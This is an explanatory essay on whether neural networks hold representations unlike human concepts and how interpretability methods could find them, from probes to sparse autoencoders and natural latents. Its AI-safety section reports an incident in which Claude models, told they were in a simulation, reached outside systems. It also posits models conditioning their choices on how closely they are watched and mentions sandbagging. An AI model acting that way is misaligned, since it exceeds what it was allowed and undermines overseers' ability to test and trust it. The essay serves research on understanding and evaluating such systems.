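# Whether neural network representations that differ from human concepts can be verified and count as knowledge

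## What it means for a network's representation to differ from a human concept

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the outline of the calculation and a training procedure, which adjusts the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the outputs. A trained network may therefore play chess better than any person even though its makers have no list of the distinctions it relies on. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to identify these distinctions, and they have mostly looked for ones that people already draw, such as whether a sentence is true or a review is favourable. Networks may also rely on distinctions that people have no word for or have never drawn. If they do, it is not obvious how anyone could verify this, or whether such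 a distinction could count as knowledge.

### Activations, directions and probes

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A single position in the list is a neuron. The list that a network computes at one place for one input is its activation at that place. This list is also a vector, so one can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often several thousand. A property of the input may correspond to a direction in this space, and a direction is also a list of numbers.

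Reading a property along a direction means taking the inner product (or dot product) of the activation and the direction, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a layer has four neurons and an admiring film review produces the activation (2, −1, 0.5, 3). With the direction (0.5, −1, 0, 1), the inner product is 1 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 5. A hostile review with the activation (1, 2, 4, 0.5) scores 0.5 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = −1, so a cut-off at 2 separates the two reviews. The score combines three of the four neurons. The third neuron has no effect on it, however large its value, because the direction's third entry is zero.

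Researchers usually get the direction from a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a labelled property from activations. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the linear version as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Here h is the activation, W holds the learned weights (in the example, the direction), b shifts the cut-off, and g turns the score into a prediction. With b = −2 and the logistic function for g, the probe gives the admiring review a probability of about 0.95 of being favourable and the hostile one about 0.05. Another method uses the line between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares this line with the probe's direction. The two can differ, so the direction researchers find for a property depends partly on their method.

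A probe's success doesn't prove that a network represents or uses a concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that all 148 concepts it tested were perfectly separable on the training examples. This is mostly because, when a space has many more dimensions than there are examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of them, including a random one. Success on new examples is better evidence that the information is present. But Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later parts of the network may not depend on it.

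### When an internal state is a representation

How much this matters depends on what one means by a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term into three levels. In the loosest usage, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires the information to bear on the system's goals, or to be in a format that a later stage could readily use. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but in a poor format, because that information becomes easy to read off only after much further processing. The strictest usage requires that the state actually affect what the system goes on to do.

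Baker and colleagues decline to rank the levels because each suits some kind of research. But the loosest level does not help much in deciding whether a distinction belongs to a network's own computation, because almost everything meets it. A more useful definition of a representation is an internal structure that varies systematically with some regularity and that the network uses in its later computation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) adopts nearly the same definition. The structure may be a single direction, a curved surface or a pattern spread over many neurons.

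Their argument for demanding so much starts by counting sets of internal states. Any such set defines a property, the property of belonging to it, and a network with N possible states has 2^N sets. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 joint states, and the number of sets of those states has 309 digits. Nearly all of these sets are junk. For example, the set of states in which the fourth decimal place of some neuron's value is odd is well defined, but it need not track anything in the input, and the later layers need not respond to it. If every set were a representation, it would be trivially true that networks contain representations foreign to human thought. The interesting claim is about the very small share of sets that the network uses in its computation.

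### What the model represents and what people can interpret

The usual notation comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In a 2022 keynote, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarised, Kim described two overlapping spaces, one for what machines represent and one for what humans represent. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) labels them M and H. The overlap is M∩H, H−M contains human concepts that the machine lacks, and M−H contains what the machine represents and people do not.

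Pierucci and colleagues use the same letters but define one of the sets differently. Their M contains the distinctions that one particular model represents and uses, and their H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. H therefore excludes human concepts that the model lacks. They call the members of M−H, the rest of M, "xeno-representations". Their definitions are more convenient for asking what is inside a given network, so M and H have these meanings from here on.

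The boundary of H is less sharp than the notation suggests. It shifts as people learn, and it depends on which people are considered. Strong chess players, for example, think in forks and pins, which a beginner has never heard of. A concept can also belong to H without having its own word. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, yet English speakers understand the distinction immediately. A representation with a familiar label may still fall outside H. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would rather give it a new name because what it responds to probably differs systematically from the human concept of sentiment. They expect the same of most concepts that humans and machines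 seem to share.

Researchers also disagree about what "concept" means. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural human description. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, holds that if people cannot comprehend what a network represents, the content does not correspond to a concept. The disagreement matters little if one speaks of a network's representations and reserves "concept" for human concepts.

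### Familiar, learnable and untranslatable

Researchers call a network's internal structures alien for quite different reasons, and it is easy to mistake evidence of mild strangeness for evidence of radical strangeness.

Often a representation is unfamiliar only in how it encodes its content. Räz mentions a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. No human category joins the two, but the likely explanation is that a network can store more features than it has neurons if features share neurons, so a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. The content, cats and cars, is still ordinary. Methods such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, are designed to separate features that share neurons. A structure of this sort is hard to interpret but still belongs in H.

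A learnable representation draws a distinction that people lack but could acquire. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, gives a similar example from human culture, the Korean word *jeong*. It means an attachment that is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic, and has to grow over time. An outsider can learn the concept with a good deal of explanation of Korean life. The standard machine example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which startled expert commentators. The move is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because superhuman play can come from computing power as well as from knowledge that people do not have, as Schut and colleagues note, and one surprising move does not show which produced it. Their study of the chess program AlphaZero is much better evidence that learnable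 representations exist, because grandmasters improved after studying positions chosen to illustrate the program's concepts.

An untranslatable representation would be one that people could not adequately express even with full access to the network. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish this from mere novelty. A centaur is new, but it combines familiar parts in a way anyone can understand. They ask instead what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A midpoint between two activations always exists arithmetically, so its existence alone is not evidence of such a representation. But if the network computed with such midpoints in a stable way, and moving along the line between the activations changed its output reproducibly, it would be using a distinction for which people have no scale. All their examples are hypothetical, and some are not very alien. One is a structure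 that makes distant words more likely to share a spelling feature, which they acknowledge can be described completely in human terms. Their definition of M−H requires only that people have no adequate concept now, so it includes concepts people could learn. Their motivation is the much stronger idea of a concept that people are incapable of having, and learnable concepts are not evidence for that.

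Strict untranslatability may be impossible. A physical network has finitely many states, so in principle one could describe any distinction among them by listing the states on each side. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any machine concept may have a description in ordinary language, though a long and cumbersome one. Whether a concept is untranslatable then depends on what counts as describing it "adequately", and the difference between learnable and untranslatable may depend on how much a person can hold in mind. Pierucci and colleagues would disagree, because on their view one could know everything that triggers a structure, everything near it and everything it causes, and still have no translation. Whether anything would then be left to translate depends on what gives a representation its content, which philosophers dispute.

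In practice, all these cases look alike at first. If a researcher cannot say what a structure means, it may be an awkward code, a distinction people could learn, or one that cannot be translated. The researcher may also not have tried the right description yet.

### Pointing, interpreting and two kinds of claim

Researchers can study a structure in a network without knowing what it means. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between designating a structure and interpreting it. Researchers designate a structure when they pick it out by coordinates or by a procedure, for example as the direction that certain steps recover at a certain layer. They interpret it when they say in human concepts what distinction it represents. Designation is enough for them to measure when the structure is active, intervene on it, and let another laboratory check the result.

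Interpretation is the riskier step, because the evidence for it usually consists of examples that fit more than one description. A network trained to recognise hangars may have a unit that responds to the parts of images that show aeroplanes. Räz objects to labelling this unit "aeroplane" because it may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the same photographs would support both readings. A picture of a striped pipe can test for this, but only after somebody has thought of the alternative. If the true description uses a distinction that nobody has drawn, nobody will think to test it, and the familiar label will remain.

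Claims about the model are also distinct from claims about the world. For example, suppose a network predicts disease from chest scans. The claim that its tenth layer contains a certain direction, and that removing this direction changes the predictions, is about the model, whereas the claim that the direction tracks something in patients' lungs is about the world. The first claim could be true and the second false, for instance if the direction tracks which hospital's scanner produced the image.

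A representation can be useful without being accurate. Baker and colleagues describe an animal's internal state for "a predator is nearby". The animal may do well even if the state is often wrong, since running from nothing does less harm than failing to run from a predator. A network's training likewise rewards whatever lowers its errors on the training task, whether or not it represents anything accurately. The M and H notation can obscure this. Schut and colleagues say they use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, so M roughly means the machine's knowledge. This does little harm in chess, where one can check a plan by playing it out. In medicine, the same shorthand would skip the question of whether direction 417 is about lungs or scanners.

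Both kinds of claim can be tested before anyone has interpreted the direction. Researchers can intervene on direction 417 to test its part in the computation without knowing what it means. If its value also predicted which patients fell ill years later, at hospitals whose data was not used in training, that would be some evidence that it tracks a real condition, even if nobody could name the condition.

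### The bearing on AI safety

Tests of whether an AI system is safe start from a list of dangers that somebody has thought of. Researchers define a danger such as deception or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), build a situation that might bring it out, and score what the system does. Pierucci and colleagues argue that such a list may be incomplete in a way that is hard for the people using it to notice. For example, a system's choices might depend on an internal variable that combines how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how near the task is to completion, in a proportion that matches no ordinary motive. Kim similarly argues that machine behaviour that surprises people is likely to come from M−H.

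The argument has limits, some of which its proponents accept. A behavioural test can detect harm without the right theory of a system's insides, since stealing a password is recognisable whatever variable led to it. The argument works better as a worry about prediction. If a familiar category describes a network's past behaviour well but is not what the network computes with, it may fail to describe what the network does in an untested situation. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to keep the existing categories and add a search that starts from the model's own representations.

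Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a real incident. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models had been told they were in a simulated network but reached outside systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Yet making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model "believed" from what it wrote. The familiar explanation of mistaken belief fitted the behaviour badly. They do not offer the incident as evidence of a non-human representation, and they report no case in which researchers traced a dangerous action to one.

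## Reasons to expect, or not to expect, concepts that people lack

AlphaZero is good evidence that a network can hold concepts that people lack but can learn, though it is a single program that plays board games. Whether other networks are likely to hold such concepts, or untranslatable ones, depends on what in their training pushes them towards or away from human distinctions.

### Olah's conjecture

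Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested that how closely a model's concepts match human ones depends on how capable the model is. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah confirmed that the description was accurate. The simplest models are easy to interpret because, as in a linear regression, each input has one readable coefficient. Larger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As capacity increases further, the concepts become clearer. Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He conjectured that this trend lasts until about human-level performance, after which concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

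Olah seems to have used "alien" to describe abstractions that people could still learn. In the comments under Hubinger's post, someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, would fall on this curve. In an answer he called wild speculation, Olah said he thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could still understand them, with more effort as they grew stranger.

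One comparison between two image classifiers is not much evidence for a curve. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, added that a network could use simple concepts that nobody manages to recover from its weights. Neuroscientists have the same trouble identifying familiar human concepts from a brain's wiring.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the rising half of the curve on nine image models. Participants studied images that activate a given unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses, none of the newer models proved easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The improvement Olah saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1 apparently did not continue.

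However, participants in that task can sometimes rule out the wrong image without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones, which reveal almost nothing about a unit. Participants still answered correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, where guessing would give 50%. When Colin and colleagues allowed for this, the two models swapped places in the ranking.

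They then designed a different test for six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders. People had to click where a feature would respond in a new image, or describe the feature in words. The four general-purpose models had less interpretable features than an ordinary classifier of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on other tasks. Six models are too few to rule out Olah's curve, since a rise followed by a fall could also produce no overall correlation. Features tended to be more interpretable when their response was more concentrated within the image, so some may be hard to interpret because they are diffuse, whatever their content.

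The falling half of the curve has better support. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared image models with recordings from a region of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, more accurate models predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best explained about half the variance. Above that level, more accurate models predicted the responses less well. They found a similar reversal when comparing the parts of images that models relied on with the parts that people had marked as important. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger vision transformers with longer training also matched human perception less well.

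But a model can become less like people without becoming harder for them to understand. Linsley and colleagues mention backgrounds, textures and watermarks among the cues that accurate models exploit. Recognising an object by a watermark is odd but easy to understand. To the extent that models use such cues, they rely on a different part of H, the representations that people can relate to their own concepts. The drift also depends on training. When Linsley and colleagues trained models to rely on the regions that people had marked, the models became more like people again.

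### Learning without human examples

A more direct reason to expect unfamiliar concepts is that some networks learn with little human guidance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites AlphaZero's self-play as an example. Such training keeps distinctions that help the network win, whether or not human players use them. Some overlap is still likely, because people have played the same games for centuries.

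Networks can also learn from signals that human senses do not provide. Pierucci and colleagues mention touch sensors that record contact as images of a deforming surface, and electronic noses that detect a chemical by how the responses of several gas sensors change. In such data, a network could find stable distinctions that match no human category of touch or smell.

The cited examples of networks that have already learned from non-linguistic data are closer to familiar concepts. TweetyBERT, which learned from canary song without labels, recovered notes, syllables and phrases. Dolph2Vec recovered dolphins' signature whistles, a category that biologists already used. A map of smells that a network learned from molecules also predicts how distantly related animals respond to odours, which suggests that it tracks something common to many species' sense of smell. However, researchers were more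 likely to notice and report structures they recognised.

A network may learn distinctions that people do not use, even from ordinary photographs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, discusses adversarial examples, in which noise too faint to see makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. One explanation is that the classifier relies on patterns that predict the right label in natural images but that people ignore. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts of this sort far outnumber the useful concepts that people employ.

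However, people can ignore a distinction without lacking the concept. People recognise sweaters by their shape, for example, but can easily describe their typical texture. Freiesleben notes that it is an open question whether people could understand all the patterns behind adversarial examples.

### What a search with human labels can find

Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar representations, which is puzzling if networks are full of unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for what they already knew. Training a probe requires labelled examples. Another method, TCAV, requires a set of images that show the concept, and Freiesleben points out that researchers would therefore need examples of a non-human concept before they could use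 TCAV to find it. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers often judge it by whether they can give its results sensible names.

If a search would turn up familiar concepts whether or not unfamiliar ones exist, its results should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether they do. The lack of discoveries from such a search doesn't prove that there is nothing to discover, but it isn't evidence that unfamiliar representations exist either.

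Human labels also fit much of a network badly, which makes the puzzle weaker. The method Network Dissection compares the region of an image where a unit responds with the region that shows a labelled concept, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Freiesleben notes that its inventors counted an overlap of just 4% as a match, and that only a small fraction of units passed even in the network they considered most interpretable. The remaining units might respond to concepts that people lack. They might also carry pieces of familiar features spread over many units, or respond to ordinary concepts missing from the list of labels.

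The same ambiguity affects a chess study that reports alien representations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They trained probes for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a pawn protects a knight). Besides standard positions, they used 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, which makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 40 of these positions for each concept.

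Probes trained on standard positions did worse on Chess960. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. Depth had a larger effect. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers of the 18-layer network but fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing would score 50% on a balanced test. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the layers most responsible for good play have moved away from human concepts towards alien ones.

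A failed probe could produce the same numbers, and some of their probes seem to have failed. Two of the three kinds used the activation at a single position in the input sequence. The third used all 79 positions, including that one, so it could have matched a simple linear probe by ignoring the other 78. Yet on standard chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower than the linear probe for every concept. The information was available, so the probe or its training must be at fault. The probes trained and tested on Chess960 alone also had at most 192 chess positions to train on, while each activation has 1,024 entries, so they could easily fit accidental patterns.

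Even if the concepts really are absent from layer 15, the network may have used them earlier and then discarded them, since layer 15 is close to the output. It could be computing something familiar there, such as how likely a move is to win, which probes for six other concepts would not detect. The high scores in early layers are ambiguous too, because they may only show that the arrangement of the pieces is still easy to read there. To show that the deep layers are alien, one would have to find out what they represent instead, which low scores for centre control and knight outposts cannot reveal.

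### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network's possible distinctions outnumber the ones people can describe. They treat an activation as a list of real numbers, so a network has infinitely many possible states, and they count any set of states as a property. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may include mathematics and computer code. All such strings can be listed by length, and alphabetically within each length, so the descriptions are countable.

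The properties are not countable, by a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor. Given the list of descriptions that pick out properties and an endless sequence of different states, we can build a new set that contains the first state exactly when the first description's property excludes it, the second state exactly when the second description's property excludes it, and so on. This set differs from each property on the list over at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

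A real network has only finitely many states, so the strict version of the argument does not apply. The ten on-off neurons considered earlier have 1,024 joint states and therefore 2^1024 properties, or about 1.8 × 10^308. A list of 1,024 binary digits, one for each state, can describe any of these properties, but very few have a short description. There are fewer than 2^100 strings of under 100 binary digits, so these strings can describe less than one in 10^278 of the properties. Pierucci and colleagues call this a complexity gap.

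These are only possible properties, and a network uses very few of them. A typical unit in the next layer adds up its weighted inputs and responds if the total is high enough. With ten on-off inputs, such a unit can pick out fewer than 2^100 of the 2^1024 properties, whatever its weights, and training settles on one of these. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question which properties trained networks represent.

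Any property that a network computes has a finite description, namely the weights and code that compute it. Any structure that an experimenter can pick out also has one, since its coordinates or the procedure for finding it are a description. Pierucci and colleagues themselves count "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t" as a finite description of a property. By that standard, researchers could never locate and test an indescribable property.

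The gap between M, everything the model represents and uses, and H is therefore a different one. A list of a direction's 4,096 coordinates is a finite description, but the direction may still mean nothing to anyone. The finite version of the argument leaves a real possibility that a network uses some distinction whose shortest description in human concepts is too long for anyone to follow. Counting properties cannot show how often this happens.

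### Training on human text

Language models can be expected to learn human concepts because they are trained to predict text that people wrote, and further training selects for behaviour that people prefer. For example, a model that tracks whether a reviewer liked a film will better predict how the review ends. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should produce a large overlap with human concepts, but see no reason to expect the overlap to be complete. Text also contains statistical patterns that no writer intended or noticed, and a model can use those to improve its predictions too.

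Researchers can estimate the overlap without choosing concepts in advance by measuring how well an activation can be rebuilt from an English description of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation from Anthropic's Claude in writing, and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

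The descriptions had some causal connection to Claude's behaviour. In one test, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, and used the second model to convert the edit into a change to Claude's activation. Claude changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

This gives some support to the expectation of familiar concepts, but the score doesn't measure how much of what Claude represents is familiar. Training rewarded the descriptions only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, so the two models could in principle pass information through word choices that mean nothing to a human reader. The descriptions also contain false claims about the text Claude was reading. The missing 20% to 40% could be ordinary content that the descriptions left out.

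The missing part may be important even if it is small. Anthropic reports that a set of patterns closely tied to what Claude can put into words, which it calls the J-space, matters a great deal for some tasks despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently and grammatically. Much of the model's work therefore happens outside the patterns most directly connected to words. That work need not involve concepts people lack, since it includes grammar, which people already study.

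### Natural abstractions and natural latents

Human text would matter less if the world itself favoured certain concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, championed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, holds that a wide range of minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. As evidence, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) notes that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Separately trained networks also seem to converge on similar representations, although this may be partly because they learn from similar photographs, text and code. The many familiar concepts found inside networks are weaker evidence, because of how researchers have searched for them.

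Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. It concerns latent variables, or latents, which are hidden quantities that an agent uses to explain its observations. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
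- **Mediation:** Each agent's latent Λ fully explains the connection between the observations. Once one knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** One can work out the value of Alice's latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses.

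For example, suppose a machine prints two tickets in the same colour, red or blue at random, and stamps each with its own random number. Colour is a natural latent because anyone can read it off either ticket and, once they know it, can learn nothing more about one ticket from the other. Bob may use a code that combines the colour with the first ticket's number. But his code must determine the colour, or it wouldn't explain why the tickets match, so Alice's concept, colour, can be recovered from Bob's.

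Temperature is a more realistic example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent. Anyone who predicts the chunks equally well and can explain what the chunks have in common must have variables that approximately determine the temperature, even if they have never heard of the concept.

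The redundancy condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection between them, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The theorem also applies when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

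The theorem's guarantee runs in one direction, so it does not rule out alien concepts. One can work out the colour from Bob's code but not the code from the colour, because the code also contains a ticket number. Similarly, if Alice is a person and Bob is a network, the theorem shows that the network's latent includes the person's concept, but not that it includes nothing else. To rule out extra content, the network's own latent would have to be natural, and for many pairs of observations no natural latent exists. Even if the network's latent were natural, the function that connects the two latents might be too complicated for anyone to use as a translation.

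The agreement condition is a more serious restriction. A chess program that beats every grandmaster predicts the winner from a given position better than they do, so its probabilities differ from theirs. The same is true whenever a network predicts something that people cannot by using a distinction that nobody has drawn. In such cases, the theorem does not guarantee that the distinction can be translated.

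## Finding internal structures without starting from human labels

A theorem about translation cannot show which distinctions a particular network uses, so researchers have to examine the network's internals. Probes are of limited help because someone must first choose a property and label examples of it. Other methods start from the activations alone, and people try to interpret the results afterwards.

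### A probe for the wrong variable

Othello-GPT shows what can go wrong when researchers choose which property to look for. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, compared with about 27% for probes on a network with random weights. More flexible probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. The model apparently represented the board, but in a format more complicated than a set of directions.

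In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs with different labels, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours". These probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

The difference arises because a linear probe can only add weighted scores, and finding a disc's colour requires multiplying them. Suppose the activation's score along some direction is +1 when a square holds the mover's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A score of +1 then means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's. To get the colour, one has to multiply this score by another that is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. No weighted sum with a single cut-off gives the same answers as that product. Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" is useful for the model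 because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

Anyone can understand "mine" and "yours", so this representation belongs in H. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour could easily have concluded that the model had no representation of the board, or an alien one. The chess probes of Lomasov and colleagues did badly in the deep layers of their network, and this too may reflect the choice of labels rather than a missing or alien representation.

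### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda and colleagues still had to think of the right variable. A sparse autoencoder gives researchers candidates that nobody has thought of. It is a separate network with two parts. To rewrite an activation h, an encoder first computes how much of each dictionary entry to use:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

Wₑ and bₑ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The list f therefore has one value for each dictionary entry, and after training most of these values are zero. A decoder then adds up the entries that remain:

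ĥ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a direction of length 1 in the activation space, and b_d is a fixed starting point. The number of entries, m, is often many times the number of neurons. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. The second penalizes the use of dictionary entries, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. The loss uses no human labels.

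Suppose a layer has two neurons, b_d is zero, and the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first version and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. An encoder with bₑ at zero and weights (1, −0.75), (−4/3, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) for the three entries would produce the second version, because the three sums are 0, 0 and 5. A dictionary can therefore describe more features than there are neurons, as long as few of them are active at once.

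The researcher assumes that shorter descriptions are more accurate, but the network may not use the fewest possible features. If the network had produced (3, 4) by adding two separate features, 3d₁ and 4d₂, this sparse autoencoder would still report 5d₃. Each dictionary entry is therefore a hypothesis about what the network represents. Training a dictionary twice on the same network can also give different results.

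The penalty for using entries can create features that look alien. Barez and colleagues list "absorption" among the known faults of sparse autoencoders. Suppose one entry is for words that begin with S and another is for the word "short". When the network reads "short", using both entries adds a larger penalty than using one, so training may build the S information into the "short" entry. The general entry then responds to words that begin with S, except "short". No person has that category, and there's no reason to think the network does either.

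Sparse autoencoders can find structure that people miss when they examine neurons one at a time. In InceptionV1, researchers had found early neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, but the set had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that fill those gaps. The method didn't require anyone to supply pictures of curves, but the detectors it found still represent a familiar concept, since they respond to curves at other orientations.

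### Features that respond everywhere except on an object

Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 entries from the activations of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on photographs without labels. They then examined which entries matter for different tasks. For recognising objects, some useful entries were what they call "Elsewhere" features, which respond everywhere in an image except on a particular object, but only if that object is present. A feature of this kind for rabbits would respond to the grass and fence around a rabbit, but not to the rabbit itself or to similar grass in a photograph with no rabbit.

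This is possible because a vision transformer passes information between regions of the image, so the activation for a patch of grass can also carry information about the rabbit beside it. Fel and colleagues interpret the features as a learned form of negation.

Someone who looked only at the highlighted regions would probably label such a feature "grass" or "background". To find the mistake, they would have to suspect that a rabbit outside those regions could affect the feature, and then compare photographs with and without rabbits. English has no word for the part of a rabbit picture that is not the rabbit, but the phrase is easy to understand. People can therefore learn the distinction, though few would have thought to put it on a list of labels.

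### Curved structures

Sparse autoencoders describe activations as sums of separate directions, which suits some quantities badly. For example, a circle represents compass bearings better than a line does, because 359° is next to 1°. A circle is a simple manifold, a shape that looks like a line or a flat sheet up close but may bend as a whole.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a more elaborate curve inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper studies how the model continues text with a fixed line width. To break a line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. This is harder because language models receive text in chunks called tokens, which differ in length.

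Their dictionary contained a family of features for this count, each active over a limited range that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. They then averaged the model's activations at each count up to 150. The averages lie along a curve that bends through about six dimensions. Because of the bends, the stretch near 40 can stick out in a direction of its own, which allows a later neuron to respond only to counts near 40. If the counts lay along a straight line, that neuron could only use a cut-off to separate low counts from high ones.

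The model also represents line width along a curve. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two curves line up when the count is close to the width. The model can then detect that the end of the line is near.

In this case the family of features and the curve describe the same structure. The curve shows that a feature active at perhaps 35 to 60 characters covers one stretch of a familiar quantity, though that range might look arbitrary to someone who saw only the one feature. However, Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by sorting activations by character count, which is a human label. The dictionary gave them a reason to try that label. If the features had followed a quantity that nobody had named, they would have had no obvious way to sort the activations.

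### Describing features and scoring the descriptions

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. The model is given passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes what they have in common. A second model, given only that description, then predicts the feature's behaviour on new text. In a detection test it predicts whether the feature will respond to a passage, and in a simulation test it predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token.

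EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* describes a more demanding test of feature descriptions. A language model replaces the sparse autoencoder's encoder and predicts the features' values from their descriptions, and the rebuilt activation is then put back into the network. If the descriptions were complete, the network would behave almost as before. But a sparse autoencoder does not rebuild activations perfectly even with its own encoder, so the descriptions would not be the only cause of a bad result.

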